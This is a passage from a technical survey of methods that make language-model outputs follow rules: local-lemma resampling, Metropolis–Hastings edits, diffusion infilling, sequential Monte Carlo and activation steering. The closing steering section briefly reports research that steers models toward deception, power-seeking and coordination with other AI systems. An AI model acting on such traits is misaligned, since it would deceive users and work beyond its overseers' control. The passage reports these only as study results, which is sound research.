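where both probabilities refer to the first draft. In the running task, no rules overlap, so the condition holds. In the hard case, the formula gives $20 \times 0.5^{20} / 0.5^{20} = 20$ redraws. With the 20 blocks of the first draft, that makes 40 block draws. In the mild case, the total is about 22. Checking each block as the model writes it costs the same, but partial rejection sampling can redraw all the failed blocks together. It finishes in an average of 5.7 parallel rounds in the hard case and 2.1 in the mild one, counting the first draft.

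The method also works for some rules that overlap. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, each independently a question with probability 1/2, and no statement may directly follow a question, so all the questions must come at the end. Neighboring rules share a sentence, but they can't both be broken because that sentence would have to be both a statement and a question. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 patterns are valid, so whole-output rejection needs about 50,000 drafts on average. Partial rejection sampling redraws two sentences at a time, 63 times on average.

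When overlapping rules can fail together, Guo and colleagues restore exactness by redrawing more of the output. The program starts with the set of rules that failed and checks each rule that overlaps with them. If that rule could fail with the shared parts as they are and some choice of contents for its other parts, the program adds it to the set and checks the rules that overlap with it in the same way. Then it redraws every part that any rule in the set depends on.

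In a longer version of the price example, suppose the pattern is 0110010, where 1 marks a sentence that mentions the price. Sentences 2 and 3 break a rule. Both mention the price, so the rules linking them to sentences 1 and 4 could fail too, and the program adds those two sentences to the set it will redraw. Sentence 4 doesn't mention the price, so the rule linking it to sentence 5 can't fail, and the program stops adding sentences. It redraws sentences 1 to 4 and keeps the last three.

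In the worst case, the set grows to include every rule, and the method becomes whole-output rejection. Guo and colleagues prove that the expected number of redraws grows only in proportion to the number of rules if $6epd^2 \le 1$ and shared parts rarely put a neighboring rule at risk. For a long answer under the price rule, the second condition holds only if each sentence has at most a 6% chance of mentioning the price, although the method may still be fast when that chance is much higher.

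The sampler in *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma* (Achlioptas, 2026) doesn't need the second condition. It adds the rules one at a time, using a random walk to turn a random solution of the old rules into a nearly uniform random solution of the new set. It works whenever $4ep(d+1)^2 \le 1$. If each rule overlaps with ten others, the failure rate can be at most 0.076%, compared with 2.5% for finding a single valid output. The exponent in the sampler's running time grows with the logarithm of the number of values each part can take, which makes it impractical for parts as varied as sentences.

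### Where text departs from the theory

A language model generates each block based on all the earlier ones. Replacing block 5 therefore changes the probability of blocks 6 to 20, which may also refer to text that is no longer there.

If this dependence counts as overlap, each of 20 rules overlaps with the other 19, so $d = 19$. The local lemma then applies only if each rule fails at most 1.3% of the time. At that rate, the failure rates add up to at most 26%, so redrawing whole answers would take fewer than 1.4 drafts on average.

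Harvey and Vondrák (2015), in *An Algorithmic Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma via Resampling Oracles*, extend the algorithm to parts that aren't independent by replacing the simple redraw with a more general repair procedure. They prove that a suitable procedure exists whenever the original lemma applies, but it may not be efficient.

Rules on tone or total length depend on the whole answer, so fixing a violation would mean redrawing every block, including those that were already fine, even if the blocks are independent. A program can still use partial rejection sampling for the local rules and then reject the whole answer if it breaks a global rule. This method is exactly faithful when the blocks are independent. If half the answers that meet the 20 local rules also meet the global rule, the hard case needs about 80 block draws instead of 40.

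We found no direct use of Moser–Tardos with a language model. The closest system is NELSON, from *Learning Markov Random Fields for Combinatorial Structures* (2022). NELSON implements a local-lemma sampler as a neural network, but learns distributions over discrete structures rather than text.

### Editing a valid output and testing the edit

One way to handle the dependence of later text on earlier text is to regenerate everything after the edit, then decide at random whether to keep the new version. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* does this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution whose total $Z$ is unknown. Like VGB, it is a random walk, but it moves only between complete, valid outputs:

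1. Generate a valid output $y$ by masking.
2. Choose a position, keep the text before it, and regenerate the rest by masking. Call the result $y'$.
3. Replace $y$ with $y'$ with the probability below, and otherwise keep $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')\,q(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current output is $y$. The unknown $Z$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The $q$ terms correct for outputs that masking proposes too often.

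The earlier five-digit example shows how fast this can work. Masking produces 00000 half the time, although its target probability is 1/17. Suppose each proposal redraws the whole string from the first digit. The program always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. After five steps, the total variation distance to the target distribution falls from 0.44 to about 0.01.

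The paper compared three ways of choosing the position to redraw from: at random, with a preference for places where the model was uncertain, or always at the beginning. On program-synthesis problems, ten steps reduced the measured KL divergence by average factors of 2.1, 2.4 and 5.1, respectively, compared with masking. Redrawing from the beginning worked best even though it keeps nothing from the current output, probably because masking often distorts the early tokens and keeping a prefix keeps those tokens.

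Keeping part of the text did slightly better in a practical test, which used the outputs as starting inputs for finding bugs in SQLite, a database program. The version that cut at uncertain positions covered 33.7% of the code's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking. It had the highest coverage of the three versions, although it was further from the target than starting over. The paper suggests that small variants of the same input may be useful for this task. Two steps gave about the same coverage as masking, so the gain required computing several more drafts.

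Parys and colleagues later compared the ten-step method with CARS on database queries. Accuracy was similar, at 56.9% and 57.8%, but the ten-step method used about nine times as many samples and had roughly twice the measured KL divergence. It also has no principled rule for when to stop, so a developer can't tell how biased an output still is. Parys and colleagues still suggest that approximate methods like this one may be more practical when CARS rejects nearly every draft.

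In principle, the same test can accept an edit in the middle of a text. Suppose the program draws a new block from the model, given only the text before it, and keeps the text after it. If the new version is valid, the block's own probability cancels and the acceptance ratio becomes

$$\frac{p(\text{later text} \mid \text{earlier text, new block})}{p(\text{later text} \mid \text{earlier text, old block})}.$$

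When the later text refers back to the old block, this ratio can be tiny, and the program rejects almost every edit. The proposals need to fit the text on both sides of the block.

### Filling gaps in the middle

Infilling models write text for a gap between two fixed passages. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere. They usually start with a row of blanks, predict tokens for all of them in parallel, fill in a few, and repeat (*Lookahead-then-Verify*, 2026). A program could therefore blank out a sentence that breaks a rule and have the model write a new one based on the text on both sides.

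Enforcing rules while a diffusion model generates text requires a different check from masking, because the fixed text may lie on either side of a gap. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, provide such a check for formats like JSON and C++. After each proposed token, their program builds an automaton that accepts every possible way of filling the remaining gaps. It then combines the automaton with the format's grammar and checks whether any text satisfies both. If none does, it rejects the token and draws another.

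The combined grammar can be very large, but the search skips at least 98% of its rules. In the paper's tests, the method made nearly all outputs syntactically valid, improved functional correctness by up to 7%, and less than doubled the average running time. The check assumes a gap can hold text of any length, so it can accept a partial output that has too few blanks left to be completed.

When the model fills several blanks at once, it chooses the tokens independently, so two acceptable tokens may clash. For rules that an automaton can express, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) samples exactly from the model's predictions at each step, restricted to combinations that obey the rules. The paper reports large accuracy gains with little extra computation. The sampling is exact only within each step, so the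 finished outputs may not follow the target distribution.

### Asking the model to revise only what failed

The simplest form of local repair needs no special model. A program checks the draft, lists the broken rules, and prompts the model to fix only those violations. This also works for tone and length, because the model can select which passages to change. It should be easier than the self-correction in Vasileva's tests, because the model doesn't have to find the mistakes.

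A model asked to fix one passage may also change others, so the program has to check every rule again after each revision. Suppose a revision fixes a broken rule 80% of the time but breaks each of the other rules 2% of the time. If a draft breaks one of 20 rules, its revision satisfies all 20 with probability $0.8 \times 0.98^{19} \approx 0.54$. When the broken rule concerns a single passage, the program can leave the rest of the draft unchanged by asking only for a replacement passage and inserting it itself, although the new passage may still contradict the text around it.

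Revised answers generally don't follow the target distribution, even if every check is exact, because the model writes them in response to a different prompt that contains the failed draft and the list of violations.

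## Growing many partial outputs in parallel: particle methods

Particle methods grow several drafts in parallel and replace the failing ones with copies of the others, whereas backtracking and local repair fix a single draft when it goes wrong. The standard algorithm is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also known as particle filtering, which roboticists used to track a robot's position long before large language models existed. Most current work on rule enforcement with SMC builds on *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023).

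### Extend, weight, resample

The program starts with $N$ empty prefixes, called particles, each with weight 1. It then repeats three steps until every particle is a finished output. In the version by Loula and colleagues, they are:

1. Extend: draw a token $a$ for each unfinished prefix $u$ from a proposal $q$, such as the masked model.
2. Weight: multiply the weight of each extended particle by
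$$\frac{p(a \mid u)}{q(a \mid u)} \times \frac{\Phi(ua)}{\Phi(u)},$$
where $p$ is the base model and $\Phi$ is a score for prefixes. In the simplest case, $\Phi$ is 1 until the text breaks a rule and 0 afterwards.
3. Resample: draw $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, then give them all equal weights.

Resampling usually makes several copies of particles with large weights and drops those with small weights. At the end, the program picks one finished particle at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

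Resampling while the weights are nearly equal discards good text for no benefit, so most programs resample only when the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, falls below a threshold. This number is $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. A common threshold is $N/3$.

### How the weights undo the distortion of masking

When the proposal is the masked model, $p/q$ is the local pass rate. In the three-digit example, where the string must contain a 0, the local pass rate is 1/2 after the prefix 11 and 1 after every other prefix. A particle that reaches 11 therefore ends with weight 1/2, and every other particle ends with weight 1.

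Multiplying masking's probabilities by the weights gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 for 110 and 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 for each of the other six valid strings, so all seven count equally, as the target distribution requires. The average weight is 7/8, the joint pass rate $Z$. In general, SMC's weights give an unbiased estimate of $Z$, so each run also yields an estimate of how rare valid outputs are.

Lew and colleagues describe this weight as "hindsight" because it penalizes a prefix that proved hard to continue within the rules. Given the prompt "The Fed says", masking had ended in "mortg", while SMC produced "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

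The correction is exact only in the limit of many particles. With one particle, the program returns that particle whatever its weight, so 110 still appears a quarter of the time. Its probability falls to 0.188 with two particles and 0.150 with ten, compared with 1/7 ≈ 0.143 in the target. The remaining bias arises because the program divides each weight by the total weight, which varies from run to run. In this example the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

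Golowich and colleagues analyze a way to remove most of this error. The program accepts a whole run with probability proportional to the run's estimate of $Z$ and otherwise starts again. With one particle in the three-digit example, it would reject 110 half the time and always accept the others, which gives each string probability 1/7. With this rejection step, the error falls exponentially with the number of particles if every value estimate is within a constant factor of the true value.

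### Why a few particles can replace a million drafts

Without resampling, the method is called importance sampling, and it scales as badly as redrawing. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. When the proposal is the base model, that divergence is $-\log Z$, so the number of samples is again about $1/Z$.

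Resampling splits this computation into steps. In the hard case of the running task, the divergence is 20 bits, one for each of the 20 blocks. With ten particles, about half break a rule at each block, and copies of the survivors replace them. The run fails only if all ten break a rule at the same block, which has a probability of 1/1,024 at each block and 1.9% over the whole run. The ten particles write 200 blocks in total, the same as ten complete drafts, but the chance that any of those drafts is valid is about one in 105,000. In the mild case, three particles are enough for a failure rate of 2%.

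SMC is not the best method for this task, because redrawing each failed block always succeeds and needs only 40 block draws in the hard case. SMC is more useful when early text determines whether later text can succeed. In the earlier example, half of all answers open like an essay and can never be both short enough and complete. A program that extends a single prefix cannot recover from that opening. With ten particles, all ten open that way in only one run in 1,024. In the other runs, the particles that open with a list can replace the rest.

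### Many rules as factors

The indicator in the target distribution is a product of $k$ factors, one per rule, each equal to 1 if the output meets the rule and 0 otherwise. A program can therefore enforce some rules through the proposal and the others through the weights without changing the target.

Loula and colleagues divide the rules by how long they take to check. The proposal enforces rules that a program can test quickly on every token in the vocabulary, such as a grammar. The weights incorporate slower checks, such as running code, which the program performs once per particle instead of once per possible token. With ten particles, that means ten checks per step instead of 100,000. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling suits rules that take an intermediate amount of time to check, and *GrammarRL* uses it as the proposal for ten particles.

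Suppose that, in the hard case, code enforces ten of the rules by redrawing failed blocks, and a judge checks each of the other ten when its block is finished. A run with ten particles then requires 100 judge readings, each of a single block, and fails about 1% of the time. If the judge could read only finished answers, the program would need 1,024 drafts on average.

Those savings disappear if a judged rule can't be decided from any prefix. Its factor stays at 1 until the end, so the weights contain no information about the rule while that information could still influence the text. If all ten judged rules were like this, ten particles would produce a valid answer in only about 1% of runs.

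A factor can come from a prompt instead of a check. Lew and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the same text under several prompts, so the target favors text that is likely under all of them. Chan and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token probabilities at each step favored vague endings such as "a great guy", whereas multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favored "Carl Sagan". The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities under a prompt that combined both, compared with 0.09 for the step-by-step scores. A developer could use one prompt per rule for tone or style, but each prompt requires its own forward pass for every token.

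### Twists: weights that look ahead

Ideally, the score $\Phi(u)$ would be the exact value of the prefix. Researchers call an estimate $\hat V$ of this value a twist when it is used as a weight. Each step multiplies the weight by $\hat V(ua)/\hat V(u)$, so the intermediate estimates cancel over a whole output. If the check on the finished output is exact and the estimates are positive, errors in the estimates therefore raise the number of particles SMC needs but don't change the distribution it approaches as $N$ grows.

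A twist can be a few lines of code. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) wanted a tutoring program to use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb. While the model writes, a text search reduces a penalty if it finds the word "enjoy". Once the text is finished, a slower parser checks the grammar. The search provides early guidance, even though a partial text usually can't show whether the requirement will be met.

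With this method, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used the requested construction 98% of the time, up from 58%. The best earlier result was 96.3%, from a model 140 times larger with a separate validation step. The baseline, ordinary decoding, drew as many answers as there were particles but kept the most probable one without checking its grammar, so some of the gain probably comes from the final check rather than from steering. McCurdy and colleagues also combined up to six constructions in one text, and report better results than an earlier system based on fine-tuning and FUDGE, which fell from 87% with one construction to 50% with six.

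Other twists are learned predictors. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes several ways to train them. One is to predict the final result from each prefix, as FUDGE does. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of target outputs from prefixes of base model outputs, and the classifier's odds are proportional to the value. Contrastive twist learning raises the estimates for prefixes of target outputs and lowers them for prefixes that the current twist overrates. The last two methods need examples from the target distribution, which are scarce when many rules apply, although SMC can supply approximate ones.

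The proposal can also use better lookahead. On function calls, sentences with required keywords, and database queries, Dang and colleagues' lookahead proposals approached the target with significantly fewer particles than masking did. With a perfect lookahead proposal, all the weights stay equal and one particle is enough.

### Copies reduce variety

Repeated resampling makes the particles descend from fewer and fewer ancestors. If the program resamples after every block in the hard case, any two of the ten finished particles share the same first block more than 99% of the time. They differ mainly near the end, so a run gives one useful answer, and getting ten independent answers takes ten runs.

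Lew and colleagues reduce this problem by making several copies of each particle, extending them, and then choosing $N$ different ones from the enlarged set. Loula and colleagues compared this method with ordinary resampling on database queries. Accuracy was 60.7% with five particles and three copies of each, and 62.0% with ten particles and ordinary resampling. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither method was clearly better.

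Beam search also extends several prefixes together, but it keeps the most probable ones instead of sampling, which favors short outputs. Under one Llama model, the completion "no" after "The Fed says" had a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but any particular long completion was even less probable. SMC avoids this bias because it samples, so the chance of getting a long completion depends on the combined probability of all of them.

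The rule for choosing the final output also affects faithfulness. McCurdy and colleagues always return the particle with the highest weight, which works if any valid answer will do but doesn't sample in the right proportions. *GrammarRL* points out that this choice is also arbitrary if the program has just resampled, because all the weights are then equal.

### What each component contributed

Loula and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on four tasks. In three of them, the proposal enforced a rule that is quick to check, and the particle weights accounted for a rule that takes more computation. The data science task used only the slower kind of rule, in the weights.

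- For planning goals, the model had to translate a description into a formal goal. The proposal enforced the syntax, and the costly check simulated a given plan to see whether its result matched the goal.
- For molecules, the proposal enforced a chemical notation, and the costly check tested whether a partial molecule was valid.
- For data science, the costly check ran the unfinished program on a test case after each line to see whether it crashed.
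- For database queries, the proposal enforced the query language's grammar, and the costly check tested whether each column belonged to the tables in the query.

The table shows accuracy with ten particles, except for molecules, where it shows a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1. The data science task used a model with 70 billion parameters, and the other tasks used models with 8 billion. "Weights" means the correction for masking. Methods without resampling apply the compute-intensive check only to finished outputs.

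| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3% | 0.13 | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Masking | 8.6% | 0.19 | – | 55.9% |
| Masking and weights | 8.3% | 0.23 | – | 59.7% |
| Masking, weights and resampling | 40.1% | 0.21 | – | 59.6% |
| Masking and costly check | 28.9% | 0.39 | – | 58.1% |
| Masking, weights and costly check | 25.7% | 0.40 | 34.6% | 61.8% |
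| Full SMC | 41.9% | 0.58 | 40.7% | 62.0% |

The components that helped varied by task and model. On molecules, resampling helped only when combined with the compute-intensive check, which provided a signal for choosing which partial outputs to keep. On planning goals, resampling raised accuracy to 40.1% without the simulator, and adding the simulator changed little. With a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the simulator raised accuracy on that task from 5.2% to 12.5%. On database queries, resampling had no effect, and most of the improvement over masking came from the weights.

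Resampling also reduced the number of particles needed. On molecules, full SMC scored 0.55 with 5 particles, while the same method without resampling scored 0.39 with 50. On planning goals, accuracy was 41.9% with resampling and 10 particles, compared with 39.3% without resampling and 50 particles. More particles helped only on some tasks. Going from 5 to 50 particles raised accuracy on planning goals from 31.9% to 61.1% but left accuracy on database queries at about 62%.

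### How many particles guarantee a faithful output

Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between SMC's output distribution and the target is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}.$$

This applies when the base model is the proposal and the program resamples at every step. $H$ is the number of steps (tokens or blocks), and $C_{\text{act}}$ is the action-level coverage, the largest factor by which any one choice can raise the chance of success.

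$C_{\chi^2}$ measures the error in the value estimates. It is an upper limit, over all steps, on the chi-square divergence between the prefixes of target outputs and the prefixes that the estimates favor. With $V$ for the true value and $\hat V$ for the estimate, the divergence at a given step is

$$\text{average of } \frac{\hat V}{V} \;\times\; \text{average of } \frac{V}{\hat V} \;-\; 1,$$

where both averages run over the beginnings of target outputs. If half the estimates are exact and half are twice too high, this is 1.5 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.125. An error that multiplies all estimates at a step by the same factor cancels out. Very low estimates for a few good prefixes can make the divergence enormous, so the paper also proves a version that ignores such prefixes and adds their probability to the error instead.

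In the hard case of the running task, $H = 20$ and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$. Checking whether a prefix has broken a rule gives $C_{\chi^2} = 0$, because all prefixes of the same length that have broken no rule have the same value. For a distance of 0.1, the bound then gives 80,000 particles, or 1.6 million generated blocks, although ten particles almost always produce a valid answer.

One surviving particle is enough to produce a valid answer, but the bound concerns the proportions of all valid answers. In the running task, a block's wording doesn't affect later blocks, so any surviving particle is a fair draw from the target, and the distance from the target is only the 1.9% chance that none survives. The bound must also cover tasks in which every particle survives and the proportions are still wrong.

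The paper constructs such a task. A model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and each 1 doubles an output's weight in the target, so each digit is a 1 two-thirds of the time under the target. Even with perfect values, SMC with ten particles writes a 1 only 65.1% of the time, because of the same bias as in the three-digit example. Over 1,000 digits, this error produces a total variation distance of about 0.39. To keep the distance small in this task, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the length.

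Most of the gap between 10 and 80,000 still seems to come from the bound being loose. For 20 digits of this deliberately difficult task, ten particles give a distance of about 0.06, while the bound requires more than 53,000 to guarantee 0.1. The paper does not determine how far the bound can be improved.

A variant with rejection avoids this bias. To fill each place in the next set of particles, the program picks a current particle at random, extends it by one step, and accepts the result with probability

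$$\frac{\hat V(ua)}{\eta\,\hat V(u)},$$

where $\eta$ is at least as large as the greatest possible ratio of the two values. If it rejects the result, it picks again. With perfect values, this is exactly faithful even with one particle, and in the running task it reduces to redrawing each failed block. The number of draws grows with $N \times H \times \eta$.

Errors in the value estimates limit a wider class of methods, those that choose which prefixes to keep without looking at later steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the estimates can be wrong by a constant factor, no such method can always succeed on outputs of $H$ tokens with fewer than about $\log H/(4 \log\log H)$ particles. This bound is only about one particle for 10,000 tokens, so it matters little in practice at present lengths, but it does prove that no fixed number of particles is enough for every length.

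### Closer sampling did not mean better answers

In a controlled test, the quantities in the bound predicted how well SMC sampled. Golowich and colleagues used one prompt to define the base model and another to define the target, so they could compute the exact values. With 32 particles, the sampling error rose as the value estimates got worse and as the two prompts' outputs became less similar.

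On mathematics problems, the same measures did not predict accuracy. A small Qwen model wrote the solutions, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored them while they were still partial. With 32 particles, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in the Math500 benchmark. When the scores were made more or less extreme on ten of the problems, larger chi-square divergence often went with higher accuracy, the reverse of what the theory would suggest.

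The likely explanation is that extreme scores eliminate wrong solutions more effectively but lose some kinds of correct solution. Losing those solutions makes the sample less faithful, but one correct answer is enough on a mathematics test. The divergences measured in the controlled tests also far exceeded the number of particles, so the bound gave no guarantee there, even though SMC worked well. A developer who needs only one valid answer can therefore make the weights more extreme than they would be in a faithful sampler.

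### When lookahead errors stay small at each step

Zhu and Lu study how accurate the lookahead must be to avoid exponential cost. Their measure, the Bellman error $\varepsilon$, is the largest relative gap between an estimate and the average of the estimates one step later. With $T$ steps, their theorem guarantees a total variation distance of at most $\delta$ if the number of particles is at least

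$$\frac{L^6\, T\, (1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta},$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which the estimate can rise or fall in one step.

If the per-step error $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the text gets longer, the particle count grows exponentially. If $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/T$, the errors compound to a factor of less than 2.72 over $T$ steps, because $(1+1/T)^T < e$. The factor $(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}$ therefore never exceeds $e^6 \approx 403$, so the particle count grows only in proportion to $T$ and the total work in proportion to $T^2$.

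Zhu and Lu also prove lower bounds for any method that can only draw from the base model and query the estimates. In the worst case, the work grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$, or $L^{2T/3}$ if nothing limits the Bellman error. Exponential work is therefore unavoidable in general unless the error per step shrinks as the text gets longer.

Large constants limit the practical use of these results. For $T = 20$, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 6,400 particles with perfect lookahead and about 1.7 million with $\varepsilon = 1/20$. The theorem also requires $L$ to be finite, so it covers graded preferences directly, but not strict rules that the base model can break, because breaking one makes the value drop to zero.

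### Tokens, memory and elapsed time

The table compares the methods on the hard case of the running task. Sequential steps are those that can't run in parallel. The figures for the last two methods are averages.

| Method | Work | Sequential steps | Prefixes held at once | Chance of a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 drafts | 200 blocks | 20 | 10 | 1 in 105,000 |
| SMC, 10 particles | 200 blocks | 20 | 10 | 98% |
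| Redrawing failed blocks | 40 blocks | 40 | 1 | 100% |
| VGB with exact values | 400 moves | 400 | 1 | 100% |

SMC generates about as many tokens as best-of-N with the same $N$. Its extra work is almost all in scoring prefixes, since resampling takes almost no time. Scoring can take most of the compute when the scorer is a large model, as in the mathematics tests, where the scorer was several times the size of the model that wrote the solutions.

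Both methods must keep the model's internal activations for $N$ texts in memory, while backtracking keeps them for one. Lew and colleagues reduce this memory use by storing the texts as a tree, so that texts with a common beginning share the activations for that beginning. Resampling creates many common beginnings, so the tree saves more memory for SMC than for independent drafts.

SMC's main advantage over backtracking is parallelism. SMC needs one round of parallel model calls per step, so the number of rounds grows with $H$, while the number of sequential moves in VGB grows with $H^2$. Backtracking is better when the output has to be very close to the target. Under Zhu and Lu's bounds, halving the allowed error doubles the work for ordinary SMC but adds only a fixed amount for VGB.

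Running particles in parallel still takes longer in practice than generating one draft. In the tests of adaptive weighted rejection sampling by Lipkin and colleagues, generating five weighted particles took 2.6 to 5 times as long as generating a single answer with the same token checks. Particles also have to wait for one another before each resampling step. A user may wait even longer for the first words, because the program can safely display only the beginning that all remaining particles share.

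## Activation steering with several behaviors at once

Activation steering changes a model's predictions by altering its internal activations as it writes, whereas particle methods only choose among the drafts it produces. Most steering studies target qualities such as tone, caution or brevity, which are hard to check on a partial answer.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which has 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To build a steering vector for friendliness, a developer runs the model on many pairs of prompts that ask the same question. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be friendly, and the other tells it to be stiff and formal. The vector is the average difference between the activations at a chosen layer:

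$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$.

During generation, a program multiplies the vector by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activation at that layer. The later layers then work from an activation more like those that precede a friendly answer. For $k$ behaviors, the simplest method adds all the vectors:

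$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k.$$

Adding 20 steering vectors takes about 160,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the 8-billion-parameter model needs to predict the token. If the strengths are fixed and all the vectors go into the same layer, a program can add them up in advance, so 20 behaviors take no more work per token than one.

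Finding good steering strengths takes more work. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) searched for a separate strength for every combination of behaviors. They tried 12 values for each combination and kept the largest at which a model judge still rated the text coherent. Twenty behaviors have more than a million combinations, although a developer with a fixed list needs to search only one combination.

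### Steering shifts probabilities but checks nothing

Like fine-tuning, steering can make a forbidden word very unlikely but not impossible. It doesn't predict whether an output will follow the rules or test the output against them, so a strict rule, such as never naming a competitor, still needs a check on the output.

Increasing the steering strength doesn't solve the problem. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, one at a time. The behavior became more noticeable up to a moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The table compares steering with telling the same model how to behave, on a scale from 0 to 100.

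| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did much worse when the behavior required specific knowledge. Results for formatting were mixed. For example, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

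Steering also produced lower-quality answers. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they probably include steering strengths well past the best setting. Still, they suggest that steering suits an instruction like "keep a friendly tone" better than a word limit, which code can check anyway.

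### Why vectors interfere when added

Steering vectors can differ in length, so when several are added together, the longest ones dominate the sum. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for several personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B. The longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest in layer 7, 1.4 times in layer 14 and 1.6 times in layer 21. The dominant trait also changed from layer to layer, so no single adjustment for length works throughout the model.

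Rescaling the vectors to equal length does not solve problems caused by their directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

If two vectors of length 1 have cosine $c$, adding both moves the activation by $1 + c$ along each direction. Adding the concise and expert vectors therefore moves it only 55% as far as intended along each, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors moves it 146% as far. When two vectors oppose each other, unequal lengths further weaken the effect of the shorter one. If their lengths were 1 and 2.8 and their cosine were −0.45, the activation would move by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter one, away from the behavior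 it represents.

If the text stays coherent only while the total change to the activations is small, adding more steering vectors means each one must be weaker, even if they are all perpendicular. Twenty perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, so each would have to be scaled down to about 22% of its normal strength to keep the total change as small as for a single behavior. This calculation ignores how later layers respond, but it suggests that methods tested on two or three behaviors may not work as well on 20.

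### Separate layers and tuned strengths

In an early test, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, 2024) combined vectors for five behaviors in Llama 2 7B, including short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and agreeableness. The model answered multiple-choice questions about each behavior. They merged the vectors in eight ways, varying whether they summed or averaged them, whether they tuned each vector's strength individually, and whether they added or subtracted the result. Only short-sightedness showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Some combinations made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

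Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on short-sightedness and wealth-seeking were about as large as when each was steered separately, but those on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. The fifth behavior, political sycophancy, had barely changed even when steered alone. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

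Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that adding vectors fails mainly when the layers and strengths are badly chosen. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One task was to answer English questions briefly and in another language. For each behavior, they tested four layers and five strengths, then added the vector at a layer where it worked well. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the brevity vector at layer 14. At the last layer tested, language steering scored close to zero at every strength.

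The combination could produce both behaviors, but it usually scored lower on average than a prompt asking for a brief answer in the other language. The score combined how often answers were in the right language, how much shorter they were and how relevant they were. Results also varied widely between languages. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the question asks how vaccines work and what herd immunity is, and the answer is a single line of broken German that never mentions herd immunity.

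Van der Weij and colleagues also got better results with separate layers. The studies used different models, behaviors and tests, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole difference. Using separate layers doesn't fully isolate the vectors, because each later vector is added to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine best when they are nearly perpendicular, as the language and brevity vectors were, apart from a slight overlap in late layers.

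### Setting the strengths together

Some behaviors have steering vectors that point in similar directions. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. Steering a model toward one of these traits also steers it toward the other.

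Their method writes the activation as a mixture of the steering vectors plus a remainder $r$:

$$h = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_k v_k + r.$$
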